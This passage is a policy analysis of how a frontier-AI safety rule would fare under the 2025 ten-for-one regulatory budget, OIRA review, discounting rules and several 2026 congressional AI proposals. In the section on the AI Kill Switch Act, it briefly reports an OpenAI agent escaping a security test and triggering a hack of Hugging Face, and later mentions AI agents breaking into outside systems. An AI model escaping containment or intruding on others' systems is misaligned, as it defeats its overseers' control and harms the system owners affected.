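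The pre-statute baseline could also cause a problem if the act itself imposes the duties and Commerce later issues a rule to explain them. Circular A-4 prescribes that baseline even for a rule that largely restates duties the act already imposes, so the explanatory rule could bring the whole $100 million a year into the budget. Commerce could limit the risk by regulating only details, such as the format of incident reports, or by issuing no rule. Clark does not say how much of an act's cost must be attributed to a narrow rule, so OIRA would probably decide.

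### The June draft in the House

The most detailed proposal of 2026 is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft for public comment on 4 June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a think tank on law and AI. The draft covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

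Most of those duties would bind developers directly. Within a year of the act's passage, a large developer would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks (those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $1 million a day. None of this needs a Commerce rule, so none of it would need offsets on its own.

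The draft also gives Commerce two rulemaking tasks, and neither has an explicit deadline:

- The department "shall prescribe such regulations as are necessary" to carry out the duties on developers. Its power to do so lapses three years after the act passes.
- The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation must issue regulations for licensing independent auditors.

A duty to issue "necessary" rules is a weak candidate for Clark's explicit requirement because it lets Commerce decide whether any are necessary, though the department could argue that the three-year limit on the first task is a timeframe. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the provision as a permission, stating that Commerce "would be authorized" to set minimum quality standards and update key definitions. On definitions, this goes slightly further than the draft, which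 only lets the centre's director recommend that Congress change who counts as a frontier developer and what counts as a frontier model.

The auditing rule has a stronger claim to being statutorily required, because large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within one year. They could not do so until the centre had issued its regulations and granted licences, so Congress would clearly expect the rule before then. But this deadline is implied, and Clark asks for an explicit one. If OIRA refused to treat the rule as statutorily required, OMB could hold it back for lack of offsets while the developers' deadline passed. The sponsors could fix this by adding an explicit deadline for the rule, such as "not later than 180 days after enactment".

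The draft's three-year lifespan would give Commerce a credible reason to count fewer years of costs, which would reduce the charge. If the draft became law at the start of 2027 and Commerce issued the example rule under it, developers would bear the costs only in 2028 and 2029. The charge under OIRA's method would then be about $138 million, an eighth of the charge for a permanent rule, though Commerce would still need ten repeals. The charge might be somewhat higher because the centre's spending on licensing auditors and reading their reports could count as a cost. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for the centre, which now gets $15 million.

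For the same three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Commerce could try to count companies' savings from this against the cost of its rule. Using the pre-statute baseline helps, because the comparison should include both the state compliance costs that Congress removed and the federal costs it added.

The June draft's provisions on developers, auditors and state laws do not mention offsets or the deregulation order. Obernolte and Trahan have since moved on to a bill called the FRONTIER Act. If that bill sets dates for Commerce's rules, the rules would get the extra time that the draft does not provide.

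### Shutdown powers for Homeland Security

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. They did so after an OpenAI agent escaped a security test and triggered a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security "shall by rule require" certain companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. The requirement covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

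Homeland Security would have to issue this rule within 90 days of the act's passage and again every year after that. The rule would clearly be statutorily required under Clark's definition. The department could therefore issue the first version on time without offsets, although it probably has enough of them in reserve. The 90-day deadline might also help it show good cause for skipping public comment, and so claim the national security exemption, but courts don't always accept a deadline as good cause.

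The yearly updates could be a bigger problem. An update that added no costs would need no offsets, but any update that raised costs by more than a trivial amount would need ten repeals. The first rule and two such updates would use 30 of the 32 deregulatory actions that Homeland Security had at the end of fiscal year 2025. The department would therefore have an incentive to leave the definitions alone, although Lieu and Moran want it to revise them every year to keep up with the technology.

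The bill would also let the department, at its discretion, order a company to act after a serious incident, for example by shutting a model down. Such an order could cost customers far more than the yearly rule. The bill has no clause on offsets, but OIRA might require them if the order worked like a significant rule. If an emergency order to one company did need offsets, there would be a strong case for postponing them.

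### Cantwell's framework and Anthropic's draft

On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles calling for enforceable safety standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

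Of the proposals, Cantwell's would depend most on agency rules, and so on the regulatory budget. Commerce would probably have to issue a significant rule to make the institute's standards binding. If audits were required before release, the cost of delaying models could also count against the budget. Cantwell's principles on standards set no deadline and do not address offsets, but she could still add both in a bill, where such details usually appear.

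Anthropic's draft would rely much less on rules. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the version that Politico obtained in October. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, assess developers and their models periodically, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

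A registration system might need only a short procedural rule, and Commerce could act on a single dangerous model without setting a general standard, so the budget would have little to restrict. Critics object to the draft for other reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised changes.

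| Proposal | Who would write rules? | Deadline for the rules | Clause on offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's June draft | Commerce and its AI centre | None stated | None in the main AI safety provisions |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | 90 days, then every year | None |
| Cantwell's framework | National Institute of Standards and Technology | None stated | None stated |
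| Anthropic's draft | Probably Commerce | None reported | None reported |

### Getting a law past the president

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse then, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Congress's interest in AI is likely to remain high. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power before the election. Lieu is one of the members leading that effort.

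Any bill still needs Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. Trump still opposed federal AI legislation in September.

A ban on offsets would be hardest to pass if Trump opposed an AI safety act, which is also when Commerce would most need the ban. Congress would have to override his veto or attach the act to a bill he could not easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill. If he supported the act, his staff could exempt the resulting rule from the order, and Commerce would not need the ban. A deadline would be easier to negotiate, since Congress routinely sets them and it would not single out one of the president's orders. Sponsors who want his signature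 could ask for a deadline and write the most important duties into the act itself.

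## What other 2025 changes in White House review would the rule face?

OIRA would review the example rule even if Congress ordered the rule or the White House exempted it from offsets. Trump changed that review in several ways in 2025. Commerce would probably have the most trouble with a new demand for clear statutory authority. A separate order makes some agencies, but not Commerce, put expiry dates in their rules. OMB has also returned to an older method of cost-benefit analysis that gives much less weight to harm avoided decades from now. OIRA now aims to review repeals several times faster than new rules.

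### Getting onto the agenda

The example rule would first have to appear in the Unified Regulatory Agenda, which began as a public notice. According to OMB's *2026 Agenda of Federal Regulations* (2026), the agenda's purpose is to tell people what is under way so that they can take part. Section 4(c) of the deregulation order made listing a requirement, so Commerce generally can't issue an unlisted rule without the OMB director's written approval.

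A new edition can take a long time to appear. The first agenda of Trump's second term came out late (Bogardus 2025, *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*). After a serious incident, Commerce would probably have to ask the director for that approval rather than wait for the next edition.

Under section 4(b) in the Federal Register text, the director may also require an agency to add a regulation to the agenda, and the agency can't remove an entry without his approval unless a law requires the removal. A White House that wanted an AI rule could put one on Commerce's agenda, but the entry alone would not get the rule written.

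The director approves planned regulations and sets each agency's cost allowance during the president's yearly budget process. In practice, Commerce would be asking at the same time for permission to write the rule and for a large enough allowance to issue it.

### Independent agencies under OIRA review

Commerce has long had to submit its significant rules to OIRA. Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed on 18 February 2025, extended that requirement to independent agencies such as the FTC and the FCC. Before the order, Congress could have kept an AI rule out of White House review by assigning it to one of these commissions. Now Congress would also have to write an exemption into the statute.

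*Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025) sets out the procedure. An agency sends OIRA a list of planned actions, marking those it considers significant. OIRA responds within ten business days with a decision or further questions. For a significant action, the agency then submits a complete draft and should expect a review of up to 90 days. OIRA can review an advance notice as well as the proposed and final rules, so an FTC notice containing only questions about AI testing would need no offsets but might still need clearance.

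OIRA can return a draft if the analysis is poor or if the rule conflicts with the president's policies and priorities. During the review, the agency may not discuss the draft with anyone outside the executive branch, and Clark specifies that this includes Congress. A committee that wrote an AI safety act therefore could not see what the White House was changing in the rule implementing it.

OIRA holds calls with members of the public, including companies, who ask to give their views on a rule under review. In July 2026 it issued guidance meant to encourage more of these calls, according to Petersen (2026), *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations*. The developers covered by the example rule would have good reason to request one.

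Two other parts of Executive Order 14215, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, could stop a commission before it had a draft to submit. Section 7 makes the president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law binding on every federal employee in the executive branch. If the attorney general concluded that the FTC's statute did not cover AI safety testing, the commission could not take the opposite view in a rule or in court without authorization. Section 5 lets OMB adjust an independent agency's funding, as far as the law allows, to stop it from spending money on a particular activity.

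### Clear authority and innovation

Trump signed Executive Order 14219 the next day. The White House's *Ensuring Lawful Governance and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Deregulatory Initiative* (2025) gave agencies 60 days to list their existing regulations that fell into any of seven objectionable classes, so that OIRA could plan to rescind or modify them. Section 4 makes the same seven classes factors in judging new rules. Two of them would matter most for frontier AI:

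- regulations on matters of "social, political, or economic significance" that lack clear statutory authority
- regulations that harm the national interest by "significantly and unjustifiably impeding technological innovation"

Commerce and OIRA have to consider these factors. The order doesn't forbid a rule that falls into one of the classes, but OIRA could return the rule for that reason.

The demand for clear authority resembles the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that the Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to "extraordinary cases", where an agency claims a new and transformative power over something of vast economic and political significance. Trump's version leaves out "vast", so it covers many more rules. In court, Commerce could argue that $100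 million a year, spread over perhaps 15 companies, doesn't raise a major question, but it would struggle to convince OIRA that the first federal safety standard for frontier AI had no political significance.

Clark tells agencies that, when deciding whether a rule is "novel" and therefore significant, OIRA will also consider the concerns behind the major questions doctrine, including conflicts with state power. OIRA would probably raise these concerns early.

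Commerce would have to defend each duty in the example rule separately. Its case is strongest for incident reporting, where it could rely on the Defense Production Act, as BIS did in 2024. Opponents could answer that Congress had industrial surveys in mind, not permanent reporting by software companies. The 2018 export control law partly supports the security duty, but no existing statute clearly supports the testing duty. The department could issue the rule without the testing duty, or wait for Congress to settle the question with an act that names the developers and the tests.

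A rule falls under the innovation factor only if it impedes innovation both significantly and unjustifiably, so Commerce could contest either point. To keep the effect small, the department could limit the rule to a few large developers and let them run the tests while they prepare a model for release. To justify the effect, it could argue that developers will invest less in research that foreign spies can steal, and point to the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

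A compulsory 30-day wait before each release would be much harder to defend. Commerce's best precedent is Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026, which includes early access of up to 30 days. The administration evidently thinks a delay of that length can be worthwhile for security. But a company can decline to join that scheme, or shorten the wait when a competitor is about to release something better, and a compulsory wait would remove both options.

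The White House also exempted "any action related to" national security from Executive Order 14219. Clark's good-cause condition applies only to the deregulation order. The example rule could therefore go through public comment and be exempt from Executive Order 14219 as a security measure, but still require ten repeals and $1.09 billion in savings under the deregulation order.

Weak statutory authority would remain a problem after the rule was issued. Section 3 of the order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing regulations that don't rest on the best reading of a statute. A later commerce secretary who doubted the department's authority could stop enforcing the example rule without repealing it.

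### Expiry dates

In April 2025 Trump also ordered several agencies to put expiry dates into their regulations. Executive Order 14270, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, applies to EPA, the Department of Energy, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, five bureaus of the Interior Department and the Army Corps of Engineers. It covers only regulations issued under certain statutes, mostly on energy, mining and wildlife. The order does not apply to Commerce, the FTC, the FCC or Homeland Security, so none of them would have to put an expiry date in an AI rule.

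A Department of Energy rule might need an expiry date. The order requiring such dates covers any regulation that the department issues even partly under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. If the department used that act to require tests of whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the rule would need an expiry date no more than five years away. The department could extend the date repeatedly, by up to five years each time, after asking for public comments on the rule's costs and benefits.

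An expiry date imposed by the president would also help the Department of Energy stay within its cost allowance, because the department would have a strong reason to count only five years of costs. Under section 5(a), an extension does not count toward the ten-for-one requirement, so the department could apparently issue a five-year AI rule, find ten repeals once, and keep extending the rule without finding ten more. It is less clear whether OIRA would charge the extra years to the department's allowance. Section 5(a) also prevents an agency from counting the expiry of old regulations as repeals.

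The Department of Energy has been slow to add the expiry dates that Trump ordered for its existing regulations. He wanted them in place by 30 September 2025, but the department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) came out on 29 May 2026. The department expected no objections, so it used a direct final rule to cover 28 parts of its regulations. Twenty-one would have expired after one year unless extended. The other seven, on matters such as classified information, worker health and the guards at nuclear sites, would have had five years.

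The Department of Energy left out its core nuclear safety rules. Contractors' protection from liability after a nuclear accident depends on those rules, and the department feared that companies would refuse its contracts if the rules might lapse. It also argued that regulations need a forced review in fields where science and technology keep changing. AI also changes quickly, which favours regular review, but a developer deciding whether to build a costly security system would want to know that its competitors would still face the same requirement in five years.

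The objectors included a group of states, which argued in the State Attorneys General's *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled "Zero-Based Regulating"* (2026) that the department had not justified skipping the usual procedure. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026, four days before it would have taken effect. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that an identical proposal, published the same day as the direct final rule, was still pending.

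The two energy commissions made more progress. Most of FERC's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025) took effect in December 2025. NRC's *The Sunset Rule* took effect on 8 January 2026, except for a provision that would have put an expiry date on the requirement to assess how an aircraft crash would affect a reactor.

### Benefits in the distant future

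OIRA would also check the cost-benefit analysis that Executive Order 12866 requires. For this analysis, agencies again follow *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Bolten, 2003), which the Biden administration replaced in November 2023 and the deregulation order reinstated.

The two versions differ most in how they discount the future. The 2003 circular uses two discount rates. The 7 percent rate approximates the pre-tax return on private investment, and the 3 percent rate approximates how people weigh consumption now against consumption later. OMB based the 3 percent rate on past interest rates on government debt. Those interest rates had fallen by 2023, and the new version set a single default discount rate of 2 percent, up from 1.7 percent in the draft, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

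The difference is large over 50 years. The table gives the value today of one dollar of harm avoided in 50 years. The last column assumes that a rule costs $100 million a year for 50 years and that its only benefit is preventing one disaster in the final year. It shows how much damage the disaster would have to cause for the rule to break even.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 of harm avoided in 50 years | Damage the rule would have to prevent |
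|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 3 cents | $40.7 billion |
| 3 percent | 23 cents | $11.3 billion |
| 2 percent (2023 version) | 37 cents | $8.5 billion |

The return to the 2003 circular mainly weakens arguments about slow or distant harms, because the discount rate matters much less when the danger is close. A dollar of harm avoided in five years is worth 71 cents today at 7 percent, 86 cents at 3 percent and 91 cents at 2 percent. Someone who expects AI models to cause serious damage within a few years can therefore make nearly the same case under either circular.

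Commerce could still show OIRA results at a lower discount rate. Clark allows agencies to add other rates where they are relevant, and the 2003 circular suggests an additional calculation at a lower rate for rules with important effects on future generations. But Commerce would still have to report results at 3 and 7 percent, and officials who disliked the rule could rely on those. The choice of rate would not affect the rule's charge under the regulatory budget.

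The circulars also differ on whose benefits count. The 2003 version focuses on American citizens and residents, and agencies report effects abroad separately. The 2023 version recommended a global view in some cases. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so most of the benefit of preventing a worldwide AI disaster could fall outside Commerce's main estimate.

The 2003 version gives agencies room to deal with uncertainty. They must present the important uncertainties, for example by giving the probability of each effect. If a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year, they must do a formal quantitative analysis, assigning probabilities to the possible values of each uncertain input and calculating how likely different totals are. Where the evidence is too thin for that, they can describe separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. If an agency can't put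 a dollar value on a benefit, it can calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, as in the table. It can also consider delaying the decision while it collects more data, though it should count the cost of waiting.

At $100 million a year, the example rule's compliance costs are far below the threshold for the formal analysis, but its other effects might put it over. Under the higher of the surplus assumptions used earlier, delaying each new model by 30 days would cost the public almost $1 billion a year, and adding compliance costs would bring the total above the threshold. The rule would also pass the threshold if it were claimed to prevent more than $1 billion of expected damage a year. Commerce would then need probabilities for events that have never happened, and OIRA could challenge each one.

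OMB does not appear to have revised the circular since the reinstatement on 12 February 2025, as its list of memoranda shows no later change up to 24 June 2026. Some economists want another revision. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, argues with some caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that newer research justifies an update.

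### Faster repeals

In October 2025 Clark complained that agencies were not putting enough energy into deregulation. His OMB memorandum M-25-36, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, sets a presumptive limit of 28 days for OIRA to review a deregulatory action that depends on facts, and 14 days for the repeal of a "facially unlawful" rule. The normal limit is 90 days, or 45 if OIRA has already reviewed largely the same information, and the OMB director can approve 30 more.

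The table compares the maximum times, assuming a 60-day comment period and no extensions. It leaves out the months an agency spends drafting and answering comments.

| Step | New rule | Repeal that depends on facts | Repeal of a "facially unlawful" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIRA reviews the proposal | 90 days | 28 days | No proposal |
| The public comments | 60 days | 60 days | No comment period |
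| OIRA reviews the final rule | 90 days | 28 days | 14 days |
| Total | 240 days | 116 days | 14 days |

Clark also presumes that agencies can skip separate consultations with states and tribes when they deregulate. The time limits on review are not binding law, and OMB may take longer on actions that are complex or likely to end up in court.

The faster schedule could help Commerce issue the example rule, because the department would need to complete its ten repeals by the end of the fiscal year. The rule itself could also qualify for the 28-day review if it displaced enough state requirements to have a negative net cost, because it would then count as a deregulatory action. But OIRA would have good reason to take longer, since overriding state law is the kind of federalism issue that Clark singles out elsewhere.

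But the same memorandum would make the example rule easier to repeal. OMB tells agencies to repeal a rule without public comment, even if no court has struck it down, when they are convinced it is unlawful and have a "reasonably good chance" of winning in court. Clark reasons that an agency has no power to keep an unlawful rule, so comments could not change the outcome. One of his examples is a rule that settles a major question based on an ambiguous statute. If Commerce stretched an old law to cover AI testing, a later secretary could use this argument to remove the rule after a two-week review.

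Clark's argument is legally doubtful. Hart-Curran and Kranz point out that an agency that changes its reading of a statute usually still has choices, such as repealing only part of the rule, and public comment helps it choose. In 1982 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that an agency must take comments even when it repeals a rule it had issued improperly. Few agencies have relied on Clark's argument. But the courts may be growing more receptive to it. In 2026 the same court excused an agency from explaining a change of position more fully, because the judges agreed that the law left it no choice.

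An agency that skips prior public comment can also get much of what it wants before a court rules. In July 2025, EPA used an interim final rule to postpone emissions deadlines for steel plants immediately, without taking comments first. Environmental groups sued, and EPA then took comments and issued a permanent version in December. In July 2026, according to Hart-Curran and Kranz, the appeals court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot because the court could offer no meaningful relief even if EPA had lacked good cause to skip prior comment. A commerce secretary who wanted to weaken the example rule could postpone its deadlines in the same way. A few months' delay matters more for AI than for steel, since a developer may release several new models in that time.

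### Instructions to remove barriers to AI

OIRA also checks whether a draft rule fits the president's priorities, and in 2025 Trump's stated priority for AI was to remove barriers to it. Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. BIS's proposed reporting rule for AI developers was an obvious candidate for that review.

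The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) directed OMB to work with all agencies to identify, revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", and cited the deregulation order as the framework. Commerce would have to justify a rule that raised developers' costs under that instruction, as well as fit it within the general regulatory budget. It could argue that the rule's burdens were necessary. The plan also supports part of the example rule, because it asks Commerce's AI centre to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks. But the centre was to do this in partnership with developers, who would have no new legal duty to take part.

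Two other documents from 2025 would have little effect on a safety rule. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes an April memorandum on the government's own use of AI, in which OMB told large agencies to publish strategies that identify barriers to adopting it. These are barriers inside the agencies, in areas such as staff and data. Trump's December order on state AI laws asked for proposals to Congress for a uniform national policy. Holland & Knight's *Trump's Second-Term Executive Orders (2025–2026)* lists the aims as protecting innovation, child safety, free speech and interstate commerce.

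The June 2026 order on frontier AI does not appear to have withdrawn the instruction to remove barriers. It keeps testing voluntary, which fits the 2025 policy. But Trump accepted that some models are capable enough for the government to examine before wider release. Commerce could cite that judgment to show that testing is not an unnecessary barrier. It would still have to explain to OIRA why voluntary testing was not enough.

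## How binding has the budget been in practice and in court?

The deregulation order has not stopped the White House from issuing costly rules that it wants. In 2026 the administration issued a fuel rule that costs more than $38 billion, and it exempted or relabeled other rules that cost billions. Agencies easily beat the ten-for-one target in 2025, partly because OMB counts cuts of any size but only significant new rules. The courts have not restrained the budget. Two lawsuits against the 2017 order failed because the plaintiffs could not prove that it had harmed them, and that order remained in force until President Biden revoked it on his first day in office.

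### The two-for-one order of 2017

According to OIRA's yearly reports, agencies beat the 2017 order's target every year, repealing more than two regulations for each new one. The table compares those results with fiscal year 2025, the first under the 2025 order. Savings are present values, in 2016 dollars for the first four rows and 2024 dollars for the last.

| Fiscal year | Deregulatory actions | Regulatory actions | Ratio | Net savings |
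|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 67 | 3 | 22 to 1 | $8.1 billion |
| 2018 | 176 | 14 | 12 to 1 | $23 billion |
| 2019 | 150 | 35 | 4.3 to 1 | $13.5 billion |
| 2020 | 145 | 45 | 3.2 to 1 | $144 billion |
| 2025 | 646 | 5 | 129 to 1 | $211.8 billion |

The ratio of deregulatory to regulatory actions fell every year of the first term, probably because agencies made the easy repeals first and wrote more of their own rules later. Over the four years, agencies completed 538 deregulatory and 97 regulatory actions, or 5.5 to one. Under a ten-for-one requirement, they would have needed 970 deregulatory actions, 432 more than they completed.

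The second term may follow the same course. American Action Forum analyzed the planned rules that agencies had labeled under the order in the July 2026 regulatory agenda. Roughly three-quarters of those due within a year were deregulatory, but only 46 percent of the later ones were. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 42 regulatory actions, which would need 420 repeals, and 95 deregulatory ones. Withdrawn guidance and saved credits could fill part of that gap. The example rule would arrive in 2028, when other agencies may be competing for the remaining credits.

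Independent researchers have been sceptical of the first-term claims. Cary Coglianese, Natasha Sarin and Stuart Shapiro analysed four years of federal rulemaking and concluded that the administration had deregulated much less than it said. Keith Belton and John Graham, a former head of OIRA, found after two years that agencies had done more to slow costly new rules than to remove old ones. Neither finding isolates the effect of the two-for-one order, since Trump's appointees would have written fewer rules even without it.

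The official savings also leave out rules that the budget did not cover. In American Action Forum's totals, which include such rules, 2018 was the only calendar year of the first term in which regulatory costs fell overall.

### What the 129-to-1 ratio compares

In the 2025 ratio, OIRA counts deregulatory actions of any size but only significant new rules. An agency that issued 50 minor rules and repealed 50 equally minor ones would report 50 deregulatory actions and no regulatory ones, even though companies would be no better off.

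About two-thirds of the 646 deregulatory actions did not change the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of rules in force. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, those 428 actions were guidance documents, policy letters and internal materials. New administrations routinely withdraw their predecessors' guidance, so many of these withdrawals would probably have happened without the order. OIRA's alternative ratio of 43 to one is based on the other 218 actions, which did change the code. Many of them removed obsolete text, such as tobacco rules for programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier.

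OIRA defends its broad count by saying that it encourages agencies to look for unnecessary burdens of every size, and notes that Canada and the United Kingdom used similar conventions. That is a fair reason to count small repeals, but it doesn't explain why the count leaves out small new rules.

Comparing similar rules gives a much lower ratio. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank that supports deregulation, looked only at economically significant rules that agencies had recently completed. CEI's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counts 25 deregulatory rules, 12 regulatory ones and 27 that were exempt or otherwise outside the budget. That is about two deregulatory rules for each regulatory one, and a wider count of significant rules published in the first half of 2026 gave nearly the same ratio, 59 to 28. These figures are rough because the agenda's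 list of completed rules also includes withdrawn ones. CEI concludes that the administration can credibly claim to be offsetting its largest rules but has not yet demonstrated the full ten-for-one.

In 2025, all four agencies that issued regulatory actions had at least ten deregulatory actions for each regulatory one, so none of this means that agencies broke the order that year.

Agencies regulated less in 2025. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that the Federal Register shrank from 107,262 pages in 2024 to 61,584, and that the number of economically significant final rules fell from 129 to 43. Part of the drop is due to the Biden administration rushing to finish rules in 2024, as outgoing administrations do. Agencies issued fewer of these rules than in the first years of Biden (70) and Obama (54), but almost twice as many as in Trump's first year, 2017 (23), when they had to repeal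 two rules for each new one instead of ten. Some of the 43 are repeals, so the comparison with 2017 doesn't prove that the stricter ratio failed, but it gives no sign that the ratio cut the number of large rules any further.

### Three decisions that produced most of the 2025 savings

The departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services account for about 92 percent of the $211.8 billion in savings. Half of the 28 agencies that completed deregulatory actions reported no savings at all. The White House (2025) also published figures for some individual decisions, and three of them make up 82 percent of the total:

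- Treasury's financial crimes office stopped requiring American companies to report who ultimately owns them ($128.6 billion).
- The Transportation Security Administration stopped making airport passengers take off their shoes ($25.4 billion).
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew a rule that regulated tests developed by laboratories as medical devices ($20.3 billion).

The ownership rule accounts for essentially all of Treasury's savings. OIRA lists it among the department's 118 actions, and American Action Forum's *Checking In on Operation Deregulation* (2026) explains that it was an interim final rule that removed 99.8 percent of the burden of the Biden-era version. The GW Regulatory Studies Center doubts Treasury's total because most of the 118 actions withdrew obsolete tax guidance. It is right about those actions, but it also asserts that none of the 118 was a rulemaking,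 which is wrong about the one that produced the savings.

American Action Forum estimates the savings from that rule at $84 billion rather than $128.6 billion, perhaps because it counts fewer years. Treasury issued the permanent version in 2026 and expected it to save only about $220,000 more a year. OIRA had therefore credited nearly all the savings before Treasury finished considering public comments. Commerce could also get credit that early if it needed savings quickly and had good cause to skip prior comment.

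The FDA's savings are harder to defend. A federal court in Texas struck down the laboratory rule in March 2025, and the agency formally removed it in September. Laboratories no longer had to comply by then, so removing it saved them very little. OIRA's willingness to credit those savings would help the Federal Trade Commission, which wants similar credit for rules it removed in 2026 after courts had voided them.

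The shoe decision saves mostly passengers' time, worth about $1.8 billion a year under OIRA's method. This saving is more genuine than one from a void regulation because people do get through security faster. An offset also needs little in common with the rule it offsets. The $25.4 billion saving would cover the charge for the example rule 23 times, although air passengers would receive the savings and AI developers would pay the costs.

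### One repeal accounts for most of 2026

OIRA does not appear to have published its final accounting for fiscal year 2026. It released the fiscal year 2025 results in December 2025, so the 2026 figures may come soon. Until then, the American Action Forum's running totals are the best guide. They cover published rules with a measurable economic effect, so they miss many of the small actions that OIRA counts.

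| Period | Deregulatory rules | Regulatory rules | Savings from deregulatory rules | Costs of regulatory rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026, to 2 July | 70 | 11 | $1.16 trillion | $45.7 billion |
| Calendar year 2026, to early September | 72 | 13 | $1.1 trillion | $45.9 billion |

American Action Forum's *A Dull End to Summer* (2026) is the source of the September figures and also reports $7.1 billion in costs from exempt rules. Agencies had about 5.5 deregulatory rules for each regulatory one, well below the target. OIRA's ratio will almost certainly be higher because OIRA also counts guidance and other informal actions.

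Nearly all the savings come from EPA's repeal of its endangerment finding on greenhouse gases and the related vehicle standards. American Action Forum puts the savings from that rule at $1.09 trillion. Without it, the government's net savings for the fiscal year to 2 July would have been about $18 billion, less than a tenth of the 2025 total.

OIRA projected savings of $1.5 trillion for the whole fiscal year. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) describes the plan behind that projection as targeting 702 rules. In July, American Action Forum added up the savings from major rules that agencies hoped to finish by the end of September and got $1.34 trillion, about $160 billion less than OIRA's projection. Most of the extra savings would have come from weaker fuel economy standards, worth nearly $220 billion. The Forum's savings total was still about $1.1 trillion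 in early September, so the fuel economy rule had probably not come out by then.

The projection is harder to reach under the order's own accounting, which puts the EPA repeal at $769 billion. With that figure, the Forum's July calculation would give a total of only about $1 trillion for the year, even with the new fuel economy standards. OIRA's introduction to the plan has no breakdown that would explain the other half a trillion dollars.

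WMAL's *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026) reports an October figure for EPA's claimed savings that exceeds OIRA's projection for the entire government. Farber (2026) calls the agency's claim "a house of cards" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, a post on an environmental law blog. The largest repeal, which covers the endangerment finding and the vehicle standards, faces heavy litigation. If the courts restored both, most of the government's savings for 2026 would disappear.

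### Costly rules that the administration wanted

The largest new cost of 2026 comes from EPA's renewable fuel rule, which sets how much biofuel refiners and importers must supply. The rule mainly makes people buy more expensive fuel. American Action Forum's *Renewable Fuel Standards Rule Leaves a Mark* (2026) puts the added cost at more than $38 billion, compared with $23 billion for the previous round under Biden, and calls it the costliest regulatory rule under the order to that date. It accounts for over 80 percent of the regulatory costs the Forum counted for the year.

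Congress requires EPA to set these volumes but has left the amounts for recent years largely to the agency, so the administration chose much of this cost. Even at the lower figure of $769 billion, EPA's savings from the endangerment repeal would cover the cost of the fuel rule about 20 times. The fuel rule costs roughly 35 times the $1.09 billion that Commerce would have to offset for the example rule. A large enough repeal evidently lets an agency issue almost any rule, but Commerce has no comparable repeal.

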